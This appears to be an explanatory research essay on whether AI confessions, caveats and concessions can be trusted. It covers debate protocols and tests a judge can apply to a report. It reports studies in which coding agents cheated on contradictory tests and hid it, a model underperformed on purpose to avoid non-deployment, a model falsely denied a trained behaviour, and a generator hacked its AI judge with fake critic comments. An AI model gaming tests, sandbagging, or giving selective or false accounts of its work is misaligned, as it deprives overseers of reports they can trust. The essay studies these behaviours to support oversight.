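Training in one kind of admission may carry over to others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives. According to the same paper, confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary answers, which could make those answers worse.

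### False confessions

False confessions limit how much a judge can learn from a model's confession, even if the model admits every real fault. The likelihood ratio of a confession is at most 1 divided by the rate at which the model confesses when it is not at fault, because it can't confess to more than 100% of its real faults.

That rate varies widely between models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned models about hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, so its confessions can have a ratio of at most about 5 or 6. For ordinary Qwen models the rate was no more than 2.5%, which allows a ratio of 40 or more.

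False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes one from a control model that had no hidden trait. The confession was specific and sounded sinister, mentioning maximising engagement and data, but most of its details followed from the question. A judge who asks leading questions may therefore get an admission that only reflects those questions.

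Denials can be just as unreliable. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide a behaviour. One of them treated its user as female, choosing feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it said it had no information, although its written reasoning stated that it knew. Because the researchers had trained the models to deny such things, this shows that false denials are possible but doesn't show how often ordinary models make them.

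### Admitting the small fault and leaving out the large one

A *selective admission* is true but leaves out what matters most. The speaker discloses only minor faults, or describes the main one so blandly that it seems minor, so the reader gets no reason to doubt the conclusion.

Ozer and Nti measured something close to this in a second study. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also said that the team would accept the work when all the tests passed. The researchers counted it as cheating if a model edited the tests or made its program pass the contradictory one.

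Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and told the user about the contradictory test in 238. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. In 97% of those 467 cases, their reasoning showed they had noticed the conflict.

| | Cheated (of 120) | Explained the conflict clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Noticed it but didn't disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
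| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 63 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 50 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 46 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 17 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 0 |
| Total | 467 | 142 | 259 | 159 |

The agents disclosed the conflict at least partly in 55% of the reports on cheating, but explained it clearly in only 30%. Many partial disclosures used neutral phrases. An agent might mention a "compatibility value" without saying that it broke the specification. In other reports, agents truthfully said that all the tests passed but left out how.

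A clear account of the conflict was a sign of honesty. The two Claude models gave the user one in 99% of their honest attempts, and the other models gave one in 30% of their dishonest attempts, so an explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 for cheating. This estimate is rough because it compares different models and the researchers measured disclosure slightly differently in the two groups. A judge can learn more by reading the explanation. "I left this test failing because it contradicts the specification" and "I changed the program to pass this test" both disclose the conflict, but only the second is an admission of cheating.

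Two language models labelled the reports, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written some of those reports itself. The original instructions also conflicted. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agents to leave such a test failing and explain why, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Some agents may have hidden the conflict because they didn't know that reporting it was acceptable.

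The same pattern appears in longer research. In the experiment described in the first section, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a training technique. The only limitation Owen and Bye mention finding in either write-up is Fable 5's passing reference to the reruns that inflated its scores. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little. They also barely acknowledged existing work, although the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on it. The statements weren't directly untrue, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

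After accounting for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a technique published by human researchers, and Fable 5's achieved none. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the published technique, which it apparently remembered from its training data. It searched the code it had been given for the technique's name but never mentioned the technique in its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell how much the two original models were cheating and how much they were confused. Either way, the write-ups would have misled a reader who relied on them.

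Confession training doesn't fully prevent selective admission. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. After confession training, it appeared to confess less on this test than before. The researchers read the transcripts and found that in most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They also warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

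A list of small admissions can make such an omission harder to notice, especially for model reviewers, which tend to repeat the limitations a report already states. Suppose the agent comparing methods A and B admits that B uses more memory, that it tested only English text and that it ran each experiment twice, but not that it gave A a tenth of the tuning it gave B. The three admissions are accurate and specific, and each could count slightly against B, but the judge can't tell from the report that the difference in tuning was left out. Ozer and Nti could count what the agents left out because they had planted the contradictory test, and Owen and Bye could because they had the transcripts.

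## Can debate make an AI commit to what it concedes?

An agent that writes a report alone can admit that it barely tuned method A and still recommend method B for its 4-point lead, because nobody is there to object. In a debate, an opponent gains by quoting that admission and arguing that the lead is no longer a reason to prefer B. The agent then has to answer the point, weaken its claim or risk losing. An opponent can also show that a caveat such as "results may vary" rules nothing out, or raise a fault that the report omitted.

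A debate can also spare the judge most of the work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI looks for faults. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

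Debate works only if each debater sticks to what it has said. Early experiments with human debaters showed how easily a debater can avoid doing so.

### How debaters avoided commitment

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI had people play the AI debaters. One debater argued honestly for the right answer to a physics question, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means. The judge knew less physics than either debater. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

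At first, the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one often avoided being caught. When asked an awkward question, it pretended not to understand, complained that the question was unclear or asked a new one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The method was unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on a debate.

When the team required more specific claims, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words instead. This resembles the *motte-and-bailey* move, in which a speaker argues for a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

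In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that water would spill from a tub because "the displacement due to the iceberg" (the amount of water it pushes aside) would increase as air escaped from the ice. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which did sink lower. If the opponent denied that water would spill, the debater could say that the phrase meant the ice and the air together. The debater could defend each claim under one meaning, but neither meaning supported both claims.

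"B is the better method" can work in the same way. It can mean that B scored 4 points higher in one test, which is true, or that people should switch to B, which doesn't follow if A was badly tuned. With an ad hoc change, a judge can at least compare the old claim with the new one, but here the wording stays the same.

The judge can't simply rule against any debater who is ambiguous. Debaters had about 250 characters to explain unfamiliar ideas, so the honest debater was ambiguous too.

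### Rules that pin a debater down

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems that the team found and the rule it added for each. A debate under these rules goes as follows:

1. Both debaters give an answer and the claims that support it. They do this at the same time, so neither can set the terms by going first.
2. Each debater reads the other's claims and can object to one of them or to the way they are combined. The other debater can concede the objection or contest it.
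3. One contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and the debaters again give claims and objections.
4. The rounds continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle, or until no contested objections are left. The judge rules on the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.
5. During the debate, either side can *cross-examine* a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a particular statement, and show the answers to the judge.

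The third rule makes it harder to change the subject. The second gives concessions lasting consequences. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was honest, so judges could treat as true anything both debaters accepted. A debater who concedes that A was badly tuned can't dispute it later.

The fifth rule deals with shifting meanings. In the team's example, the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is 8, but the dishonest debater says 9. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five, counting three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7).

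The opponent misleads by counting 5 twice. Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and either answer exposes the mistake.

| The copy's answer | Primes in the range | What the honest debater attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5, up to and including 10 | 7 | The claim that there are two |
| From 5 to 10, including both | 5 and 7 | The addition, because 5 was already in the first range |

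In the team's version, the copy gives the first answer, and the judge only has to decide whether there are one or two primes above 5 and up to 10.

If the honest debater asked the opponent the question in the middle of the debate, the opponent would know which claim was under attack and could choose the convenient meaning. A copy of the opponent from before the attack doesn't know this. Copies can't communicate with one another or with the opponent, so they can't agree on a story. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A copy may also refuse to commit, for example by saying that a claim is neither true nor false. If the opponent later relies on that claim, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal.

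People can't be copied, so the team suggested using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The team thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but didn't measure whether it did.

Another rule protects honest hedges. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning with a score based on the logarithm of the probability that each debater gave to the actual outcome:

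honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

dishonest: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184

The honest debater's average score is higher because the dishonest one loses heavily in the rare cases when the claim is false.

### Arguments too large for either side to check

The rules assume that an honest debater can find the flaw in a bad argument. The original theory of debate guaranteed this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The OpenAI team found that, with ordinary debaters, a dishonest one could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

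Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find.

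The dishonest debater can split each claim in two, round after round. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 small claims. If only one is false and nobody knows which, a judge who checks one at random will find it about once in 1,000 debates.

The honest debater can only say, "There is a flaw somewhere, but I don't know where." That statement is true and important, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The judge will find that every step it checks is right in the sound argument, and that nearly every step is right in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano think the judge could learn to distrust the RSA argument, because searching for factors is obviously harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they found less conspicuous obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

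This is a serious gap in plans to use debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it can help show that an advanced AI is safe.

### Turning "there is a flaw somewhere" into numbers

In *prover-estimator debate*, a debater no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for a claim, and the other, the estimator, only states probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the steps:

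1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator says how likely each is to be true, and how the answers depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That claim becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, human judgment settles whether the remaining claim is true.

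If the prover correctly says whether the estimator's probability was too low or too high, it earns more the further off that probability was. Let *p* be the estimator's probability and let *t* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the last round, the prover earns *t* − *p* if it called the probability too low, *p* − *t* if it called it too high, and nothing if it called it about right. In earlier rounds, the prover earns points by finding that the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit its probabilities for the smaller claims.

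Suppose the prover's argument needs ten smaller claims to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance. It can still give the main claim no chance at all, because it has also stated that one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a claim at random and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

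0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So the prover gains nothing, on average, from hiding the flaw. The estimator expresses its admission that it can't find the flaw as a set of probabilities, and the prover can gain only by showing that they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can find good enough probabilities without much more computing power than the prover has.

However, the estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by giving many steps probabilities that are slightly too low. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the steps cause only small errors in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each step has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error.

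Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the conclusion that most studies support the drug is stable with ρ = 4. If each of those studies has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be wrong, because exactly one step might always fail.

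When a prover has only unstable arguments, the procedure rejects them whether they are right or wrong. This protects the judge from false conclusions but can make the judge miss true ones. The first version of the proof, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the error in July 2026.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but said it does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and Irving also said the biggest question for experiments is how to design a training set-up that could demonstrate the theory's predictions.

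### What a critic earns by conceding

Recent experiments use a simpler form of debate. One model, the *generator*, answers a question, and another, the *critic*, comments on the answer. A judge then votes several times on whether the answer is right. If *r* is the share of votes for the generator, the generator's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

Suppose the answer is right and the judge would accept it in 98% of votes if the critic confirmed it. The critic then earns 0.02 for confirming it. If a made-up objection would win 10% of the votes, the critic earns 0.10 for making it, which is five times as much.

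More generally, let *c* be the share of votes against the answer when the critic confirms it, and *o* the share when the critic objects. Objecting pays better whenever

*o* > *c*

The condition doesn't include whether the answer is right. A right answer makes both numbers smaller, but an objection will usually still win more votes than a confirmation, unless the objection is so weak that the judge takes it as a sign that the critic found nothing wrong.

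If a critic learns to object to every answer, it is equally likely to object whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge can learn only from the objection's content. The OpenAI team had a similar worry, that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection with a better chance than that, even one it knows is unsound.

Charging for failed objections would change the calculation. If the critic lost *k* points for each vote that its objection failed to win, its average earnings from objecting would be

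*o* − *k*(1 − *o*)

With *k* = 1 and *c* close to 0, a debater would gain from objecting only if the objection won more than half the votes. Barnes and Christiano used a mild version of this idea. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute, so that dishonest debaters couldn't keep returning to the same question indefinitely.

Even when conceding the main question never pays, granting a side point can, because it may add to a speaker's credibility, as some two-sided messages did. Suppose a critic has a serious objection to how the agent tuned A, and a feeble one about B's memory use. If it presses both, the judge accepts the tuning objection 40% of the time, and the memory objection wins 2% of the remaining cases. The critic's chance of winning is

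0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 41.2%

If the critic instead grants that memory doesn't matter, it seems fairer, and the judge accepts the tuning objection 50% of the time, so the critic gains by granting the point. But if the memory objection could win 20% of the cases where the tuning objection fails, pressing both would succeed 52% of the time, and the critic would do better to keep the memory objection.

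These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a debater will tend to grant points that were unlikely to win anyway. A generator does the same when it admits a small fault to protect its main claim. Debate doesn't remove the reward for such concessions, but it gives the other side a reason to point out that they give up little.

### Critics that stopped conceding

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this payoff to train a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which played both generator and critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model learns from another's judgments. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times and didn't change during training. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

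The questions were competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the generator on the judge's votes with no critic, and in another run they rewarded it directly for right answers.

Without a critic, the generator learned to *hack* the judge, earning more votes while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written in the voice of the judge or a critic. In one, the generator invented a critic who conceded every step of the argument, and the real judge accepted the solution even though the answer was wrong.

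With a critic, the generator didn't develop this habit. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was rewarded for right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on right answers. The researchers put more weight on later training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. That matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

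The debate runs also learned more slowly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. The slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Training had a less welcome effect on the critic. In most runs, its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues report that it often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Another version told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution and never to suggest that one was correct. Training produced the same behaviour with both versions. As the payoff predicts, the reward for objecting overrode the instruction to be fair.

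The researchers made this observation while reading transcripts, partly with automated help, and didn't report how often critics conceded to right and wrong answers. Some early concessions may have been mistakes, so a better critic might have made fewer. But the generator also became more accurate, which should have given an honest critic more solutions to confirm. Counting concessions to right answers before and after training would show how much honest agreement was lost.

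Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the reason. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It learned much more slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have changed its vote too rarely.

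Trained critics sometimes found real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In one debate, the critic declared a correct solution wrong because of a special case that the generator had checked, and the judge rejected the objection. In another, the critic asked the judge to examine the generator's correct calculation of a derivative "carefully" but never said that it contained a mistake. This warning was empty because it could be given about any calculation.

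How well the judge handles such objections depends on its ability and on the rules. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. The researchers then limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which made the contest fairer but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations from the generator's solution. Letting the generator reply helped this weaker judge but not the usual one.

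### Letting the critic agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a debate format in which a model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then says whether it agrees and argues for its view. Both sides can win or both can lose. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which the model defends its own solution rather than an assigned one. They did not train the models on the results.

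The tests covered five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The table shows how much a critic improved the judge's score, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in the cases where its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Change in score | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
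|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and had no clear effect on the other two. The gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant.

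In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check, such as a counterexample it could test against the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony, and unchecked objections can't hold a debater to anything.

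Elasky and colleagues can't say which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. With only five pairs, general capability could also explain the difference, since the three pairs that benefited were the most capable. The checking rates for the programming problems come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict.

Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, a share that fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairs. The share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. On the programming problems, a second independent defender of the solution helped the judge less than a critic did, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text. After the critic's first statement, further rounds of argument made almost no difference.

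A critic's agreement is more informative here than in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because the critic isn't rewarded for objecting to everything. But it is far from a guarantee that the solution is right, since these critics' mistakes were usually agreeing with a bad solution rather than inventing a fault in a good one.

Training might also undermine this format. If a critic were rewarded whenever the judge accepted its view, it would have no reason to attack a right answer the judge was going to accept. But it would have a reason to endorse a wrong answer the judge was going to accept, and the generator would benefit too. Opposed rewards prevent this cooperation but also rule out honest agreement. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early experiments, but the results were no better than training without a critic.

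Neither experiment used cross-examination or tested whether a debater would weaken its own claim after conceding a point. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on the generator's original answer, and Elasky and colleagues' debaters couldn't change sides. An agent that compares training methods could withdraw only part of its claim, keeping it for small models but not for large ones. To reward that, the judge would have to score each part separately, because a single verdict on "B is better" gives the agent a reason to defend the whole claim.

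## How can a judge test a particular caveat or concession?

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to attack an AI's empty caveats. Most people who read an AI's report have no opponent to do this for them, so they must examine the caveats themselves. American courts have long had a similar task with companies' warnings, and American intelligence agencies have had one with analysts' warnings.

### Warnings to investors

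When a company's forecast proves wrong and its shares fall, investors often sue, and the company often replies that it warned them. Courts must then decide which warnings count as a defense.

In 1988 a business controlled by Donald Trump sold $675 million of bonds to pay for the Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City. It told investors it believed the casino would earn enough to cover the interest and repay the debt. The casino opened in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Bondholders sued, and in 1993 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against them. The sellers had warned that the casino was unfinished and had no record of earnings, that nobody had run one of that size in Atlantic City, and that it therefore might not earn enough to pay its debts. These warnings were about the same forecast the bondholders complained about. The court added that a "vague or blanket"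 disclaimer, which merely says that an investment has risks, would ordinarily not have been enough.

Congress wrote a similar rule into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which gives forecasts a *safe harbor*, or protection from private lawsuits. A company can qualify by labelling a statement as a forecast and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make results differ materially from the forecast. It can also win if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Several courts have treated these as separate routes, so a good enough warning can protect even a forecast that its author did not believe. Someone judging an AI's argument has no reason to copy this rule, though it may be a sensible way to limit lawsuits, because they want to know whether the claim is true.

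A warning can name particular risks and still be inadequate. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, considered a suit against Baxter, a medical company whose shares had fallen from $43 to $32 after disappointing results. Baxter had listed risks, such as competing products, alongside its forecasts. Investors alleged that it knew of other problems, including the closure of plants that made low-cost dialysis products and the loss of several batches of a product through sterility failures. The court let the case continue because it could not yet tell whether Baxter had listed the risks it thought most important. It also noted that the list had stayed the same while the risks changed. But the court did not expect companies to foresee everything. A warning that discloses the main risks a company faces can still be adequate if an unlisted one causes the trouble.

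Both of the court's observations apply to AI reports. If an agent lists the same five limitations for every experiment, it is probably not describing the particular experiment, even if each limitation is specific.

Courts disagree about whether it is misleading to warn that something "could" happen when it already has. Facebook told investors in its report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors alleged that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let their claim go ahead, because a reader might take "could" to mean that no such misuse had happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, thought in a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, that a reasonable investor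 would infer little about a company's present state from a warning about future harm.

The Ninth Circuit's view is the safer one for a judge of AI reports. "The gain may shrink when A gets the same tuning budget" reads like a guess about an experiment nobody has run. If the agent has already run it and found that the gain vanished, the sentence is true but hides the most important result in the report.

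The safe harbor also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, since an extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a lawsuit. An AI that earns credit for each limitation it states has a similar incentive.

### From words to numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year to be "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that produced the assessment, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked his own colleagues, who had approved the wording with him, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

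Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and American analysts still write mostly in words. But a 2015 directive gives them seven levels of likelihood with a numerical range for each. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades scoring experts' political predictions. In the forecasting tournaments he helped to run from 2011, every question had a deadline and a stated way of deciding the answer, and every forecaster had to give a probability. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues tested the common objection that such figures are falsely precise. They rounded the probabilities in 888,328 forecasts about world politics to a few levels, as if the forecasters had been limited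 to phrases such as "likely" and "very likely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information.

Those forecasters were people, and many of them had practice and regular feedback on their results. A language model can produce a percentage as easily as it produces "probably", and its "70%" may be no more informative. To find out, a judge has to compare the model's percentages with what actually happened.

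### Scoring a stated probability

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that forecasters still use. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the *Brier score* is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

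Suppose the research agent finds that method B beats method A by 4 points on a small model. It could add "The gain may not generalise" or "There is a 30% chance that the gain is under 1 point on the large model." Someone then runs the experiment on the large model.

| Caveat | Score if the gain is under 1 point | Score if it is 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|
| "30% chance that the gain is under 1 point" | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
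| "May not generalise" | None | None |
| The same, read as a 5% chance | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| The same, read as a 90% chance | 0.01 | 0.81 |

"May not generalise" can't be scored, because it gives no probability and doesn't define the event. Readers can supply both, but they will supply different ones, as Kent's colleagues did. The agent can also choose the meaning after the result is known. It can say that it warned everyone if the gain vanishes, or that it mentioned only a remote risk if the gain holds up. If it picks the most convenient reading each time, it never scores worse than 0.01.

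An agent that gives a number will sometimes get a bad score, such as the 0.49 in the table, even if the number was right. The score is useful over many forecasts because honesty gives the best average. If the real chance of the event is *q*, the average score for saying *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The agent can change only the first term on the right, and that term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the real chance is 30%, saying 30% gives an average of 0.21. Playing the risk down to 5% raises the average to about 0.27.

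An agent also scores better if it can tell its strong reports from its weak ones. Suppose two agents each write 30 reports, and in each set the gain turns out to be under 1 point in 9 of them. The first agent gives a 30% chance of this in every report and averages 0.21. The second gives a 10% chance in 20 reports, and the gain is under 1 point in 2 of them. It gives a 70% chance in the other 10, and the gain is under 1 point in 7 of them. Its average is lower, and therefore better, at 0.13. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a reader decide which results to distrust.

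The OpenAI team that studied debate used a logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how harshly it penalizes extreme mistakes. If an agent gives a 0.01% chance to something that then happens, its Brier score is just under 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A judge who cares most about rare disasters may prefer the logarithmic score.

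### Six tests

A judge with one report in hand has no long record to score. These six tests are for that situation.

| What the judge does | What this can expose | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches the caveat to an unrelated claim | Wording that would fit anything | An invented detail passes |
| Deletes it and rereads the conclusion | An inconsequential concession | Some honest caveats are minor |
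| Asks for a condition, a threshold or a probability | Vagueness | The AI can make up a figure |
| Asks what the AI would now do differently | Token agreement | The AI may promise anything, or give way to the question |
| Asks again in a separate conversation | Habit and capitulation | Copies of a model share its blind spots |
| Compares the admitted faults with faults found independently | Omissions | Searches miss some faults and raise false alarms |

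A judge can move or delete a caveat in a few minutes with only the report. Questioning the AI requires access to it, and looking for faults independently requires access to its code, data or records.

The research agent's two caveats were "Results may vary and further work is needed" and "The gain disappears when A gets the same tuning budget."

A judge can attach the caveat to a claim on a different subject and see whether it still fits. The sentence about results that vary would fit a report on a new fertiliser or a change to a bus timetable, but the tuning caveat would make no sense in either. The claim should come from a different subject because a caveat can fit many similar claims without being empty. The tuning caveat would fit many other comparisons of training methods because many of them really have the fault. If a caveat fits only similar claims, the judge should still ask whether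 the agent checked it in this case, since an agent that had never run the equal-budget comparison could have written the same tuning caveat and passed this test.

**One test is to delete the caveat.** The judge covers it, decides what the rest of the report supports, then uncovers it and decides again. Without the tuning caveat, the report supports switching to B, but with it, the report gives no reason to prefer B's accuracy. If the agent recommends B anyway, its concession had no effect on its recommendation. Deleting "Results may vary" changes neither of the judge's conclusions.

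A concession or caveat can be real even if deleting it would leave the conclusion unchanged. An agent comparing A with B may have already answered the point, for example by tuning A further and finding that its score hardly moved. Or it may have already limited its conclusion to fit the caveat. If it concludes only that B is better on small models, deleting a sentence about untested large models doesn't affect that conclusion.

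**A judge can ask for a condition, a threshold or a probability.** The answer can make a vague caveat useful or show that it is empty. An agent asked how much results vary might reply that B's score changed by up to 0.5 points between runs, which would make chance an unlikely explanation for a 4-point lead. If it replies only that this depends on many factors, the caveat is still too vague to use. The tuning caveat already has a condition, the equal budget, but the judge could still ask how many settings that means and how small a gain counts as having disappeared.

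A model can always produce a figure, so the judge should ask where it came from. In this example, a log of the runs would be enough. The Facebook case suggests also asking, after any "may" or "could", whether the thing has already happened.

**A judge can ask what the agent would do differently because of the caveat.** An agent that means its caveat about tuning should withhold its recommendation, or at least run the fair comparison first. If it says it would do nothing differently, it should explain why. When an agent says "further work is needed", the judge can ask which experiment should come first and which result would reverse the recommendation.

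The agent can answer without having to act on its answer, so watching what it does is a better test. The judge could give it 20 more hours of computing time and see whether it uses them to tune A. A model that takes "Are you sure?" as a hint that it is wrong may also take this question that way and withdraw a sound claim. Asking "What would you change, if anything?" makes it easier for the model to answer "nothing".

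If the agent conceded the tuning problem after a user objected, the judge can present the same experiment in a new conversation, leave out the objection, and ask for the experiment's main weakness. If the agent still brings up tuning, it probably did not concede just to please the user, because nothing in the new conversation shows which answer the judge would prefer.

The judge can also give the agent experiments with and without the fault, to test whether it writes the caveat out of habit. Suppose it writes the tuning caveat for 16 of 20 experiments in which A was badly tuned and for 2 of 20 in which both methods had the same budget. The caveat is eight times as common where the fault exists, whereas "Results may vary" would probably appear equally often in both sets. Repeating the test does not help with a fault that the agent never thinks of.

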